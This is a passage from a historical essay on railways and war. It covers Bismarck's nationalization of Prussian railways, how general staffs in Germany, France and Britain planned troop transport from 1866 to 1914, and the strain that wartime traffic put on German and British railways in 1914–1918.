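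Revenue is harder to judge, because the government promised more than one thing. The Spectator reported that during the election campaign Bismarck told voters the purchase would lower charges, especially for heavy goods, improve the service and still produce a profit. Savings from unification were supposed to pay for this. The magazine's writer thought the plan feasible. In the longer article that October, the magazine said Bismarck did not want to make money from the railways at all and would sacrifice some for political power. He may have been willing to risk a loss at first while hoping for a profit later, as the cabinet did when it spoke of temporary sacrifices for future gain.

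Another explanation is that profitable state railways would give the government a yearly income without its having to ask parliament for a new tax. Bismarck knew from experience how useful that could be. In the early 1860s the Prussian lower house refused to approve the budget in a dispute over army reform, and he governed without one. In 1865 his government raised funds by giving up its right to buy out the Cologne–Minden railway company.

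The evidence for this motive is indirect, which is unsurprising because the government needed the deputies' votes and was unlikely to tell them about it. In the short run, Bismarck still depended on parliament, because the deputies had to approve the contracts and the borrowing. Rudolf von Bennigsen, a leading National Liberal, wanted "the necessary guarantees" for the public in return for his support. Railway income probably made later governments less dependent on new taxes, but it is less certain that Bismarck began buying railways for this reason.

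The Spectator itself attributed the purchases to Bismarck's wish to strengthen the Empire against its member states. His actions from 1873 onward support this explanation. He tried imperial supervision, then imperial ownership, and turned to Prussian ownership only when both had failed. If his aims for Prussia had been purely fiscal or military, he could have started with Prussian purchases several years earlier, although the attitude of the lower house would have made them difficult.

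### Historians on whether ownership mattered

Japanese Marxist historians, drawing on Friedrich Engels, used the phrase "Bismarckian nationalization" for a purchase that the economy did not need, made by an authoritarian government that put the military first. Banzawa reports that they applied the idea to Japan's railways as well as to Prussia's. The argument conflates a lack of economic need with a military purpose, since a government may also make an economically unnecessary purchase of railways to gain power or revenue.

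The economic historian Rainer Fremdling accepted the economic half of the argument. In 1975 he stressed the vitality of the private companies and held that state ownership mattered little to the growth of German railways. He thought the purchases reproduced the old inefficiency "on another level", and that only ownership by the Empire could have prevented this. Prussia joined up its own lines, but a wagon from Berlin to Munich still crossed from one railway administration to another.

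Other historians see the state as more important. Jürgen Kocka emphasized the civil service's influence on how German railways were managed, including private ones. Railway directors often came from state service and had the same legal or technical training as officials. If so, a change of owner may have altered daily operations less than supporters or opponents expected. Dieter Ziegler traced the move from mainly private to state railways in the different German states and saw in it the beginning of wide government intervention in the economy. His view is compatible with Fremdling's, since state ownership could change the role of government a great deal while doing little for the growth of the network.

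The historian Yamada criticized the label "Bismarckian nationalization" on different grounds, arguing that regional diversity was essential to German industrialization. The failure of 1876 supports him on one point, that German railway policy did not follow a single military or economic plan. Member states with their own railways could refuse to take part in one.

### Results for the treasury and the army

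The railways were very profitable for the state. In the decades before 1914 they became Prussia's largest source of revenue, and the treasury came to rely on their surplus. The gamble of buying during a slump had paid off, but it also changed the government's interests. In 1879 the cabinet had criticized companies for putting dividends ahead of cheap transport. Once the state owned the lines, every cut in freight rates reduced its income unless the cut attracted enough new traffic. Rates did fall over time, but merchants who wanted lower ones now had to make their case to the finance ministry instead of a company's directors.

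Investment in military track faced a similar difficulty. The state could borrow more cheaply than most companies and pay for a loss-making siding out of profits elsewhere. But the money came out of a surplus that other parts of the government wanted, so the army still had to compete for it.

Maybach also did not act afterwards as though he had bought the railways mainly for war. In 1883 Wiebe, a technical official of the Imperial Railway Office, died. His duties had included preparing the railways for military use, along with timetables, accident reports and late trains. Maybach advised Bismarck that the post could stay empty for a time without harm, and the office had no replacement until October 1884. The vacancy may have mattered little to the army, since the general staff planned its own transport, but it suggests that military preparation was not Maybach's first concern.

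Customs policy, the costs of a divided network and Bismarck's wish for more control over Germany explain the timing of Prussia's purchase and the cabinet's argument for it better than defense does, so the purchase was not made chiefly for the army. The hope of revenue made it easier to justify. Defense strengthened the case for a state role, and the army benefited from having an owner that could build what it needed, but state ownership did not guarantee that the government would agree to the army's requests. In 1889, when the state already owned most of the main lines, Bismarck and Maybach turned down a military request connected with mobilization.

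## Railway sections of general staffs and the planning of military transport

Prussian staff officers and railway officials began planning troop transport together about fifteen years before the state bought most of the main lines, and they had to deal with dozens of private and state managements. The French and British armies later planned with companies that remained largely private. One can therefore compare the three countries to judge how much planning and ownership each mattered.

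### The Prussian railway section and the campaign of 1866

According to the history site HistoryNet, Moltke added a railway section to the Prussian general staff in 1860. Pratt dates the section to 1864, which is more likely. He writes that until 1861 Prussia had done no more than issue ordinances on moving large bodies of troops, and that the American Civil War, which began that year, prompted Prussia to go further. HistoryNet gives no evidence for the earlier date, though neither account cites a founding order.

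The railway section's first war was against Denmark in 1864, when Prussia moved more than 15,000 men and 4,600 horses 175 miles by rail in six days, instead of the sixteen that marching would have taken.

Two years later the staff was using the number of available railway lines to calculate how quickly armies could assemble. In April 1866, Moltke estimated in *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* that Prussia's five lines could concentrate its army on the Saxon and Bohemian border in 25 days. Austria, with one line into Bohemia, would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men there. If Bavaria let the Austrians use its line from Regensburg to Prague, they would save about 15 days.

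Moltke then worked out how many men Austria could have in place on the thirty-first day. A single line could bring at most 100,000 from Hungary, Galicia and the military frontier in the south-east. With the Bavarian line as well, Austria could bring 182,000 from its eastern and central provinces. The second line therefore added roughly 80,000 men, about twice the size of Bavaria's own army, and Moltke worried more about the railway than about the Bavarians. He also concluded that Prussia should decide on war before Austria did, and if possible at once.

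When war came that summer, an executive commission in Berlin directed the transport. Its members were a general staff officer and an official from the commerce ministry, which supervised the railways. Line commissions assisted it on the individual railways. Nearly 200,000 men and 55,000 horses reached the frontier in about a third of the time they would have needed by road. This was an easy test, since Prussia mobilized gradually and, as Die Grenzboten points out, the war did not make very great demands on the railways.

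Contractors and officers at the base sent off food and fodder as fast as they could, and the railway companies had to accept whatever arrived for dispatch. Nobody had arranged enough sidings or labour at the destination, and railway staff said that unloading was not their job. Loaded wagons soon filled the stations near the front, while elsewhere traffic stopped for lack of wagons. Crews left long trains of empty wagons standing on the track. Each company managed its own wagons and took no interest in shortages on other lines. Orders passed through so many people that one East Prussian battalion travelled in the opposite direction from the one intended.

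Sending more trains than a station could unload made things worse. Suppose a station can unload 100 wagons a day and receives 150. After ten days, 500 wagons are waiting, and none of them can go back for another load. Once they fill the sidings, they block the track to the unloading platform, and the station can no longer unload even 100 a day. The only cure is to hold trains back at the point of dispatch, but no one in 1866 had both the information and the authority to do that.

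### The regulation of 1867

After the war, a committee of staff officers and railway officials under Moltke drew up new rules. The king approved them on 2 May 1867, and most other German states adopted them. The army kept them secret until it went to war with France in 1870.

A central commission, with members from the general staff and the ministries of war, commerce and the interior, prepared the plans. Two of its members, a staff officer and a railway expert, formed the executive commission and supervised military transport as a whole. Line commissions of army and railway officers sat at the main traffic centres. They passed orders to the railways in their districts, set the timetables and routes of military trains, and decided where the men would stop for meals. The railway officers could tell the army officers whether a line could meet the army's needs before anyone gave the order.

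The rules were weaker on supply. They made one inspector-general for each army responsible for railways along with reinforcements, food, ammunition, telegraphs, post, roads, hospitals and prisoners. They were also written on the assumption that each army corps, a force of several divisions, would have its own railway line, but by 1870 there were too many corps for that.

### Two armies and their railways in 1870

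Between 24 July and 3 August 1870, nine lines carried the German armies to the French frontier in 1,200 trains. HistoryNet puts the number of men at nearly half a million, but Pratt's figure of 350,000 is safer to use because it comes with totals for trains, horses and vehicles. Most of the plan worked, but some trains were badly delayed. On one route, troops reached Giessen eleven hours late and had their first warm meal after 21 hours of travel. The first train to Homburg in the Palatinate kept to the planned forty hours, but the next took ninety.

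The supply jams then came back. So many trains of provisions followed the troops that they blocked the lines along the left bank of the Rhine as far as Cologne and Frankfurt. From 11 August supplies could move only on the express order of the intendant-general or an inspector-general. Even so, 2,322 loaded wagons were standing on five lines on 5 September with 16,830 tons of food for the Second Army, enough for 26 days, while some of its men were hungry. Late in the war the army transferred control of railways from the inspectors-general to the executive commission at royal headquarters, but officers with different chains of command went on issuing conflicting orders.

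France's companies had started earlier. On 15 July the minister of public works told the Est, Nord and Paris–Lyon companies to place all their transport at the army's disposal, and the first troop train left Paris about 24 hours later. In the next eleven days they ran 594 troop trains with 186,620 men, and in nineteen days they carried 300,000. French trains held about 314 men each, compared with 292 on German trains. Only two accidents occurred in the first three weeks. France also had fewer and larger companies, and four-fifths of its network was double-tracked.

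The army was not ready for these trains. In March 1869 the war minister, Marshal Niel, had appointed a commission of officers, officials and railway company representatives to plan military transport. It met 29 times and drafted a scheme much like the Prussian one, but Niel died and nobody put it into force. Germany brought its units up to full strength before sending them to the frontier, while France tried to do both at once. A French regiment might therefore arrive at the station with a third of the men the railway company had provided carriages for, and staff filled the space with soldiers from other units or with stores. On 21 July one general telegraphed from Belfort that he could not find his brigade, his superior or his regiments.

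At the other end of the line, the station at Metz had four miles of sidings and could unload 930 wagons in a day. The first infantry to arrive waited there for hours without orders, and the supply staff refused to unload wagons because they did not know whether the troops would stay. The army then asked for transport for 30,000 men. Railwaymen had forty trains ready with steam up within four hours, but no troops came. The army cancelled the order, repeated it and cancelled it again. Meanwhile the sidings filled and the jam spread to the main lines. The chief supply officer at Metz telegraphed to Paris for a million rations, although some of the food he needed may have been in the wagons outside. German troops eventually captured about 16,000 French railway wagons at Metz and elsewhere.

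Officers on both sides used railway wagons for storage. German stations had commandants whose job was to make officers unload the wagons, but the French had nobody with that authority. That authority explains the difference between the two armies better than railway ownership does. Private companies ran the main French lines, but German planners also had to deal with about fifty railway companies and nine commerce ministries. Planning helped Germany concentrate its troops faster, but so did having nine separate routes to the frontier.

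### Line commissions and their powers after 1871

A new regulation of July 1872 transferred wartime control of railways from the officers responsible for roads and supply depots to a separate military department. The department was under an inspector-general, who coordinated the railways with the roads and depots. The regulation also separated lines near the fighting from the rest of the network, as the War Services Act did a year later. Further rules were added until few officers or railwaymen wanted to study them, and a regulation of January 1899 reorganized them all more clearly.

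Under the 1899 system, the Prussian chief of the general staff decided how the army would use the railways in war and prescribed the preparations. The railway section gathered the technical information and did much of the detailed work. Each line commission now normally consisted of one staff officer and one senior railway official, with station commissions under it to supervise movements at the stations. An officer travelling with troops commanded them but had no authority over the train. The field service regulations of 1908 required him to obey the railway officials and forbade any interference with the running of the line.

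There were 20 line commissions in 1899 and 21 from 1904. *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, an article on German mobilization, reports 26 military line commands before the First World War. An officer headed each command, with the railway official as his deputy, so the army seems to have had final authority by then.

### How the staff made a military timetable

The general staff worked in mobilization years, which ran from 1 April to 31 March. To prepare a timetable, the section first recorded which lines had double track, how steep they were, how many engines and wagons each railway owned, and what platforms, sidings and water supplies the stations had. The Imperial Railway Office supplied data every year, and the section's officers went to check what was missing.

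The planners also needed a list of units at war strength, from which they calculated how many railway cars to provide. An army corps needed 170 passenger cars for officers, 965 freight cars for men, 2,960 for horses and 1,915 flat cars for guns and vehicles, according to *Railroads During Mobilization-5*. Horses, guns and vehicles took up about four-fifths of the 6,010 cars. Giving each battery a few more horses could alter the timetable more than adding several hundred infantrymen.

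The standard military train had up to 110 axles and a capacity of 600 tons, and each freight car held up to forty men or eight horses. Trains averaged 30 kilometres an hour on main lines, a slow speed that planners chose so that a train could lose time and still keep to the schedule. Using one speed also let them put an infantry train in a slot meant for artillery without recalculating the times of the trains behind it.

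Planners could dispatch a train every twenty minutes on a double-track line, or 72 a day, and every forty minutes on a single-track line. The German plan used fewer slots. According to HistoryNet, it ran fifty trains a day on each line with a four-hour pause for catching up, which meant an average of one train every 24 minutes during the other twenty hours.

Stations could limit traffic more than the track did. The planners allowed fifteen minutes to unload a train of infantry, twenty for horses and two hours for artillery. If artillery trains arrived every twenty minutes, six would be unloading at any moment, so the station would need six ramps. *Mobilization-3-Planning* suggests that this is why small villages in the Eifel hills, near the Belgian border, had such extensive tracks and ramps. The staff also had to find places along the route where hundreds of men could eat within an hour,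 and villages at the end where they could sleep. It estimated that a company needed about ten houses, and medical officers inspected the wells.

The staff then assigned each corps a line, a set of departure times and an assembly area. In March it sent the new orders to the corps and the line commands. At each corps, the staff officer responsible for operations wrote them into a mobilization calendar, which listed what had to happen each day. Because the calendar was top secret, he could not give the work to clerks. The generals who would command the armies received their deployment orders in sealed envelopes, to be opened on mobilization.

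Railway managers had their own mobilization books. *Mobilmachungsvorbereitungen der Eisenbahndirektion Frankfurt a. M. für 1898/1899*, a file from the railway section of the Großer Generalstab, contains lists of journeys for the first five days of mobilization, a calendar of deadlines and a book of military trains, all for the Frankfurt directorate alone. Staff officers also practised in railway war games, in which umpires declared a line destroyed or changed the deployment without warning.

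The whole timetable then needed revising for the next April. Some revisions were large, as in each of the last two mobilization years before the war, when the army expanded greatly. From 1912 the planners included local trains for civilians and essential goods. In the autumn of 1913 they began recalculating everything for an average speed of 40 kilometres an hour, and had not finished when war broke out.

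### One army corps

A corps needed about 140 trains and usually received twenty slots a day, one an hour with a four-hour pause, so its departures took seven days. The trains averaged 43 wagons, fewer than the standard length allowed, presumably because planners kept units together and some loads reached the weight limit before the length limit.

Suppose this corps has to travel 600 kilometres and its first train leaves at midnight at the start of day one. Running time is twenty hours, and two meal stops add two more, so the train arrives at ten that night. The 140th train leaves at seven in the evening on day seven and arrives at five in the afternoon on day eight. If it carries guns, unloading lasts until seven. Many troops then had to march another 50 kilometres or more, which would bring the last of them into position around day ten.

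Doubling the distance would add twenty hours to the running time. If the corps received forty slots a day instead of twenty, it would finish leaving three and a half days sooner. The number of slots therefore mattered more than the distance, but a corps with forty of the fifty daily slots on its line would leave only ten for everyone else. The staff gave some high-priority corps thirty or forty slots and made others wait.

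Distance had a larger effect on the supply of wagons. If a train can go out, unload, return and load again in two days, forty sets of wagons are enough for twenty departures a day. The corps then needs about 1,700 wagons, each making three or four trips, instead of 6,010. For a journey twice as long, it would need nearly twice as many. Some corps from Pomerania and Silesia spent up to four days on their trains in 1914, and their wagons would not have been available again for about a week.

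### France builds a transport staff

After its defeat in 1871, France started from the Prussian organization. In November 1872 it set up a superior military railway commission of twelve, with members from the public works ministry, the army, the navy and the large railway companies. The commission advised the war minister on new lines, station facilities, rolling stock and the training of troops. By 1883 France had added seventeen laws, decrees and instructions on the subject. Two decrees of 1884 codified them, and a law of 28 December 1888 provided the basis for three more decrees on the commission's powers, railway troops and the military railway service. The rules in force in 1902 filled more than 700 pages.

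The French general staff's transport section, the Fourth Bureau, directed the planning. Each large railway network had a permanent commission made up of its general manager and a general staff officer. The officer was responsible for the military side of any measure, and the manager for providing the company's resources. An officer and the stationmaster formed a similar local commission at each important station. This arrangement addressed the main complaint of 1870 by stopping unit commanders from giving the railways whatever orders suited them.

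When war broke out, the companies had to give the state whatever lines and rolling stock it needed. The war minister decided what the railways carried in the interior, and the commander-in-chief decided what they carried in the zone of the armies. Ordinary railway staff ran the trains in both areas, except close to the front.

French planners also dealt with the supply jam by routing goods through large depots instead of straight to the front. The depots sent one train of provisions a day to a regulating station for each line of communication. The station sent one train a day forward and kept another day's food in reserve, so the front received about as much as the troops ate. If the army moved, the station could redirect the next train before it became stuck.

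France tested parts of the system in peacetime. In 1887 a trial mobilization sent 150 military trains out of Toulouse without interrupting ordinary traffic. In September 1892 a temporary station dispatched 25,000 men in 42 trains in under eight hours, or one train every eleven minutes. A German lieutenant named Becker wrote in 1893 that his army should be able to expect as much of its railways.

### British managers write the timetable

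Britain started much later. Until 1911 the government forbade its military planners to discuss the mobilization of the British Expeditionary Force, the army for service overseas, with anyone outside the War Office. Officers could calculate what transport the force needed but could not ask the railway companies whether they could provide it. *A fruitful collaboration* (Phillips, 2020) describes how Henry Wilson, who became director of military operations in August 1910, got the rule changed. Wilson told his chief in January 1911 that no table drawn up in his office had practical value until the railway companies had worked it out in detail. He received permission to consult them the same month.

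The War Office then sent the companies a list of units, with each unit's men and equipment, the stations it would leave from, and the day and hour it had to reach its port. The companies worked out the timetables. The London and South Western Railway owned the docks at Southampton, the main port of departure, and became the link between the army and the other railways. One of its clerks took each train's arrival time and worked backwards to the time it had to enter the company's lines. The neighbouring company worked back from that time across its own network, and so on to the station where the unit would board. Wilson's office decided between trains that clashed.

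The army changed the composition of its units every year, so the companies had to repeat much of this work. The changes sent to the London and North Western Railway in the winter of 1912–13 were so drastic that it set up a special department for them. Amendments of December 1913 were expected to take four months, and the new scheme came into force on 1 April 1914, the day Germany's mobilization year also began. Major Marr Johnson typed and proofread the final timetables himself and finished in July.

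The War Office files that Phillips used show that Britain had a thorough, updated railway plan, although HistoryNet lists Britain with Russia as the powers that lacked one. The British plan was smaller than the German or French one and had no alternative version. On 2 August 1914 the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, asked whether the force could mobilize immediately and embark later. A transport officer, Captain Henry Mance, showed him that this would cause trains from different programmes to clash or upset the supply of rolling stock.

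German planners had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 1913 they had dropped their alternative deployment, which put the main effort in the east. During the mobilization the commander of the Third Army wanted two of his corps taken farther west than planned, and railway officials refused. General Hermann von Staab, a railway specialist, argued after the war that the railways could have moved four armies to the eastern frontier by 15 August. Nobody tested his claim, but an exact timetable clearly made improvised changes difficult.

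### Ownership and planning compared

By 1914 Prussia and most other German states owned their main lines. Private companies ran most French railways and all the large British ones. The British government took control on 4 August but left a committee of railway managers to run the lines. The results for 1870 come from Pratt, and those for 1914 come from HistoryNet for Germany and Phillips for France and Britain.

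| Country and year | Owners of the main lines | Men carried | Trains | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German states, 1870 | Companies and states | 350,000 | 1,200 | 11 |
| France, 1870 (first part) | Companies | 186,620 | 594 | 11 |
| Germany, 1914 | States | Over 3 million journeys | 11,000 | 17 |
| France, 1914 | Mostly companies | About 1.3 million | 4,278 | 14 |
| Britain, 1914 | Companies | Over 334,500 | 1,408 | 14 |

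The German totals for 1914 are the least certain. *Mobilization-3-Planning* gives 20,800 trains, 2.07 million men and 118,000 horses. The train figure probably includes journeys that brought reservists and equipment to their units before the main movement. The horse figure can't be right, because five army corps alone needed enough wagons to carry that many horses at eight to a wagon. HistoryNet's figure of 860,000 horses is more plausible. Its figure of 11,000 trains averages about 650 a day, which fits a plan for fifty trains a day on each of the thirteen double-track lines leading west.

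Germany, France and Britain all delivered their armies roughly on schedule in 1914. Wilhelm Groener, head of the German railway section, was responsible for transport to the front (1914-1918-online, *Groener, Wilhelm*, 2016). One bridge at Cologne carried 2,150 trains, about one every ten minutes. In France, up to 380 trains a day ran during the concentration. The London and South Western Railway had sixty hours to receive 350 trains at Southampton and took 48. Only one train was late on the first day, by five minutes. Fog in the Channel delayed the ships, and more than a day's worth of troops collected in camps around the port before the ships caught up.

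State ownership was therefore not necessary for moving an army on time. All three successful systems had a timetable that officers and railway managers prepared together in peacetime and revised regularly, and someone with authority to settle conflicts. French companies had also run their trains competently in 1870, but by 1914 the army knew when its troops had to be at the station.

Ownership might still have mattered for construction, since a state railway could build ramps in a village without persuading shareholders, but private companies also built for the army when the government arranged it. French staff officers worked with the Est company to provide enough double track and passing loops near the German frontier. The British government secretly paid the London and South Western to remove a bottleneck on the route to Southampton.

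The figures cannot be used to rank the three systems, because Germany moved several times as many men as Britain, some of them across the whole country, while many British units had only a short journey to the coast. The guards brigade travelled from Farnborough to Southampton in eight trains in one day. British trains were also lighter and faster, and a battalion that filled one train in France needed two in Britain. The first British unit to board a French train took five and a half hours to load, compared with the ninety minutes the French allowed.

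The cases also do not show what planning can achieve without compulsion. The British companies came closest, because they worked on the timetable for more than three years before the government took control of them, but they knew it had the legal power to do so. No major power with private railways went to war in 1914 without a plan, so the best evidence of what happens without one is still France in 1870, whose army was much smaller than those of 1914.

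## Military and civilian traffic in Germany and Britain, 1914–1918

The military timetables of August 1914 covered only the first weeks of the war. Armies and civilians then had to share the same lines for four years. In Germany, where the states owned the main railways, a transport crisis in the winter of 1916–17 damaged the whole war economy. Britain took control of its private railway companies but left their managers to run the trains.

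### Germany after the deployment

Wilhelm Groener, who had headed the railway section, became chief of field railways in August 1914 and directed military transport. His power was greatest in occupied Belgium and northern France, where the army ran the lines itself. From 1915 it did so through a military directorate in Brussels. Inside Germany, the state railways kept running their own trains, and the line commissions passed on the army's demands, as the War Services Act provided.

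During the 1914 deployment, the military timetable left civilians little more than the local trains and essential goods that planners had allowed for since 1912. The railways could restore ordinary trains as the last troop trains cleared the lines. In August 1916, *Organ für die Fortschritte des Eisenbahnwesens* (1916), the technical journal of the German railway association, remarked that the public took it for granted that trains ran as in peacetime and gave little thought to how this was possible. The remark opens an article on changing the materials railways used and consuming less of them, so engineers were already having to economize.

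Trench warfare increased the army's need for trains. According to Klauser (2016), in *Die regionale Bedeutung der Eisenbahn im Ersten Weltkrieg*, a study of the lines near the Belgian border, Germany made up for having fewer soldiers than its enemies by moving divisions between sectors. The same lines carried supplies forward and wounded men back. In December 1914 Groener decided that the connections between Germany and the western front were inadequate and ordered new ones. Contractors and army engineers took only four months to double the track along the 46.5 kilometres between Trois-Ponts and Rivage, finishing in May 1915. But the new 45-kilometre line from Aachen to Tongeren, which needed tunnels and bridges, did not open until February 1917, when the railways were already in crisis.

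### The winter of 1916–17

The railways' difficulties began in the repair shops, which were short of skilled workers. Engines and wagons deteriorated, but Klauser writes that great effort kept the effects within limits until August 1916. That autumn the railways had to move the harvest as well as freight for a new armament programme. A long winter of hard frost and heavy snow followed, and public traffic was close to paralysis.

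By the autumn of 1917 Germany had more railway wagons than before the war, but demand had grown much faster. *German Railways in War Time*, an article that the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion took from the Frankfurter Zeitung and printed in January 1918, puts the stock of July 1914 at about 622,000 wagons. The railways had since added about 91,000, or 15 percent, and 4,153 locomotives. Before the war they carried an average of 4.2 million tons of potatoes a year, and in 1916 they carried 6.5 million. In September 1917 alone, potatoes took 65,000 wagons, or about 43 trains a day at fifty wagons to a train. French planners had expected a double-track line to carry roughly that many trains in wartime. Grain that had once come by sea and up the Rhine now crossed Germany by rail. Many wagons were also away in Belgium, Poland, Romania, Serbia and Courland, a region on the Baltic coast.

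A railway's capacity also depends on how quickly its wagons come back. Suppose 700,000 wagons each take four days to load, travel, unload and return. The railways can load 175,000 wagons a day. If frost and broken engines stretch the round trip to five days, they can load only 140,000. Making up the difference would take another 175,000 wagons, almost twice as many as Germany added in the first three years of the war. Coal shortages could make the delay worse, because both the engines and the works that repaired them burned coal.

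Klauser reports that troop movements always had priority over freight, and that in December 1916 this severely restricted supplies for the ore district of Lorraine and Luxembourg. The army needed steel made from that ore, so giving its troop trains priority reduced the supply of a material for its own guns and shells. Food deliveries had to be improvised. At the end of January 1917, the town of Oberhausen, in the Ruhr coalfield, received 65 tons of potatoes in eight heated passenger carriages because the potatoes would have frozen in ordinary freight wagons.

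### The Hindenburg programme and lost munitions

The armament programme was named after Paul von Hindenburg, who became chief of the general staff in August 1916 and led the army with Erich Ludendorff. It called for a vast increase in weapons and munitions within a fixed time. Much of the effort went first into building new factories for guns and explosives. These factories used iron, coal and labour, and needed trains to bring their materials, before they produced anything.

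Groener, who had moved to the War Food Office in May 1916, became head of a new War Office (*Kriegsamt*) on 1 November. According to 1914-1918-online, the office's task was to coordinate the war economy. This put one of the army's best railway specialists in charge of the programme, but he no longer controlled military trains and did not set the programme's targets. He fell out with the supreme command and left for a post at the front in August 1917.

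By the middle of that year, Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, was describing finished and half-finished factories all over Germany that could not produce because they lacked coal and workers. The economic historian Harrison (2014) quotes his conclusion that munitions output would have been greater without the "monster programme", if the army had ordered only what existing factories could make. In this account, the transport crisis left the army with fewer munitions. The railways had carried coal and iron to building sites, and the new plants then competed with working factories for the remaining coal.

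Helfferich disliked the policy he was judging, and nobody can measure how many munitions Germany would have made without the programme. Harrison infers from incomplete figures that monthly production of explosive powder after mid-1916 was about three times the earlier rate. EBSCO's *Hindenburg Program Militarizes the German Economy* also attributes some increase in weapons to the programme, along with major disruption to coal production and transport. The army did get more munitions than before, but Helfferich claimed that the same coal and iron would have produced still more in the older factories. This is plausible for plants that stood idle but unproven for the programme as a whole.

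The shortage of trains also affected the armies directly. During the battles of spring 1917, supply trains from the port of Duisburg to the Sixth Army in northern France often came to a stop between the German border and Liège because the Liège district had too few locomotives. This also happened on the new Aachen–Tongeren line, whose two additional tracks could not help much without enough locomotives.

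### What the authorities changed

The new chief of field railways, Colonel von Oldershausen, tried to get more out of the existing wagons by ordering changes to speed up their circulation and increase their loads. He also had more trains made up entirely of wagons for a single destination. These trains could pass through the marshalling yards without stopping for sorting, so each wagon came back sooner.

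Oldershausen wanted barges to carry more industrial goods, but Klauser notes that inland shipping could not adapt so quickly. Traffic through the main German Rhine ports rose only from 33.3 million tons in 1916 to 33.7 million in 1917, about 1 percent, so Germany's busiest river gave the railways little relief. Early in 1917 the army also assigned more people to the lines it ran, increasing its railway troops from 95,900 to 132,200 and the number of prisoners of war and civilians working for them from 39,600 to 72,100. These workers were then unavailable to mines, farms and factories.

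By the autumn of 1917, civilian traffic had fallen to about 51 percent of its peacetime mileage, according to the Frankfurter Zeitung. Yet passenger receipts had returned to their 1913 level, so the remaining trains must have been very full. Despite an appeal to travel less at Christmas 1916, the railways had sold 50 percent more tickets than the year before.

The railway managements considered requiring travel permits so that they could refuse unnecessary journeys, but gave up the idea because the Prussian railways alone sold more than a million tickets a day. Judging the need for each journey would have taken a large staff and led to unfair decisions. They decided instead to roughly double fares, shorten or cancel express trains, and stop selling tickets at crowded stations once a train was full. The higher fares rationed travel by ability to pay. The managements also limited each passenger's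 total luggage to 50 kilograms, mainly to deter food hoarders. Soldiers filled nearly 70 percent of the space on fast trains, so the army cut leave as well.

### Blockade, overload or command

Another explanation of the crisis places less blame on the generals. Zeller (2018) argues in *Coal* that the British naval blockade weakened Germany until it could no longer fight, and that Britain's control of coal was a weapon Germany could not counter. If his argument extends to the railways, blockade and overload caused the breakdown, and better decisions at headquarters would have made little difference.

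The blockade added to the load on Germany's railways by moving grain from ships to trains and making railway materials scarce. Before the war Germany had imported 20 to 25 percent of the calories its people ate, so home-grown food now had to travel farther to replace them. Harrison points out that the Allies' combined prewar output was more than three times that of Germany and its partners, which left Germany less able to absorb mistakes. France had difficulties too, although it could still import by sea. In January 1917 Swiss newspapers carried a report that called the coal shortage in Paris a catastrophe.

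However, the blockade had already lasted two years when the railways got into serious trouble, and it explains the coal shortage poorly because British warships could not stop trains leaving the Ruhr. Productivity in the mines was falling for other reasons. Jopp (2021), using data on all the Ruhr mines, estimates that the use of prisoners of war accounted for 36 percent of the yearly fall in productivity at the average mine that employed them. A typical prisoner produced about a third as much as a regular miner. The prisoners still added to total output, but they could not replace the skilled men who had gone to the army.

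The army also caused some of the overload. It had taken wagons into the countries it occupied, and it launched a building programme just as the harvest came in. Harrison gives full weight to the Allies' greater wealth but still concludes that the generals who ran the German war economy from 1916 "made some terrible mistakes". *The pity of peace*, an economic history of Germany's war, likewise points to both an inadequate resource base and probable misallocation.

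Blockade and limited resources left German railways with so little to spare by 1916, but the Hindenburg programme better explains the crisis that winter, which frost made much worse. The main error was to order more factories than the mines and railways could supply. Oldershausen could make better use of wagons, but not enough to make up for that decision. An instruction to put military trains first did not help him choose between coal for an old munitions works and bricks for a new one.

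### Britain takes control of its companies

The British government had held the power to take over railways since the Regulation of the Forces Act of 1871. Railway Wonders of the World's *Railways at War* recounts that Parliament passed the act shortly after Prussia had used railways to defeat France. Section 16 let the war secretary take possession of any railway by warrant once an order in council had declared an emergency. He had to renew the warrant every week while the emergency continued, and the owners had a right to compensation.

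The government used this power to take legal control of the railways on 4 August 1914, but the people who had run each railway in July were still running it in September. Three weeks after the takeover, Walter Runciman, president of the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, told the Commons that the companies kept the management of their lines, subject to instructions from or through an executive committee (Hansard, 1914).

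The Railway Executive Committee consisted of the general managers of the ten leading companies and worked under the general direction of the Board of Trade, according to The National Archives' *Records inherited and created by the Railway Executives, 1914-1918 and 1939-1947*. Herbert Walker of the London and South Western chaired it, and Sam Fay of the Great Central was his deputy. *The Membership of the Railway Executive Committee in World War One* (2012) notes that the companies' directors, who represented the shareholders, had no seats. The committee already existed before the war and had prepared for its new role, so the government did not have to create a railway administration during mobilization.

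A separate council set the military requirements. It worked under the army's direction and included representatives of the Admiralty and the Board of Trade. According to *A Popular History of The Great War*, the council drew up general schemes for moving troops and supplies, and the committee carried them out.

The committee also had great influence over civilian freight. An MP complained to Runciman that restrictions on cotton leaving Manchester had brought Ulster mills close to shutting. The government regularly referred questions like this to the managers, who knew which lines were full and where wagons were waiting. But they were not obviously the right people to decide how much employment in Ulster mattered, and in practice part of that decision had passed from ministers to railwaymen.

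In August 1914 the British government warned passengers that facilities for purposes other than naval and military ones "may for a time be somewhat restricted". Stronger limits came in January 1917, when most ordinary fares rose by half and the railways withdrew many trains. Germany also raised fares to discourage travel, but did so some months later and by a larger amount.

### The guarantee of 1913 receipts

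Britain compensated the railway companies by guaranteeing their net receipts, the money left after paying working costs. If these fell below their 1913 level, the government made up the difference. In return, it paid no fares or freight charges for its own traffic.

A hypothetical company takes in £10 million in 1913 and spends £6 million running its trains, leaving £4 million. In 1917 its civilian customers pay £9 million, but higher wages and free military trains raise its costs to £8 million. That leaves £1 million, so the government pays it £3 million to restore the 1913 figure. If a troop train then displaces a coal train that would have earned £100, the company's receipts fall by £100 and the government's payment rises by the same amount, so the managers can give the troop train the slot at no cost to their shareholders.

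The coal merchant is worse off because the guarantee protects railway companies, not their customers. The guarantee also gives the company less reason to economize. If managers save £100 on fuel, the government's payment falls by £100. When fares rise, the extra revenue reduces that payment before it benefits shareholders.

The British state guaranteed railway companies' net receipts and left directors to decide how much to distribute. *Technik und Wirtschaft* (1917), a German journal, reported slightly inaccurately that the state had promised the companies a dividend matching that of the last year before the war. This report would have made British shareholders' incomes look fairly safe to a German reader.

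The British government's terms with the railway companies were informal for an arrangement covering most of the country's transport. When an MP asked the Board of Trade in April 1919 to publish the agreement, the Board's spokesman offered copies of press notices from September 1914 and April 1915, and explained that later correspondence had elaborated and partly modified the terms (Hansard, 1919).

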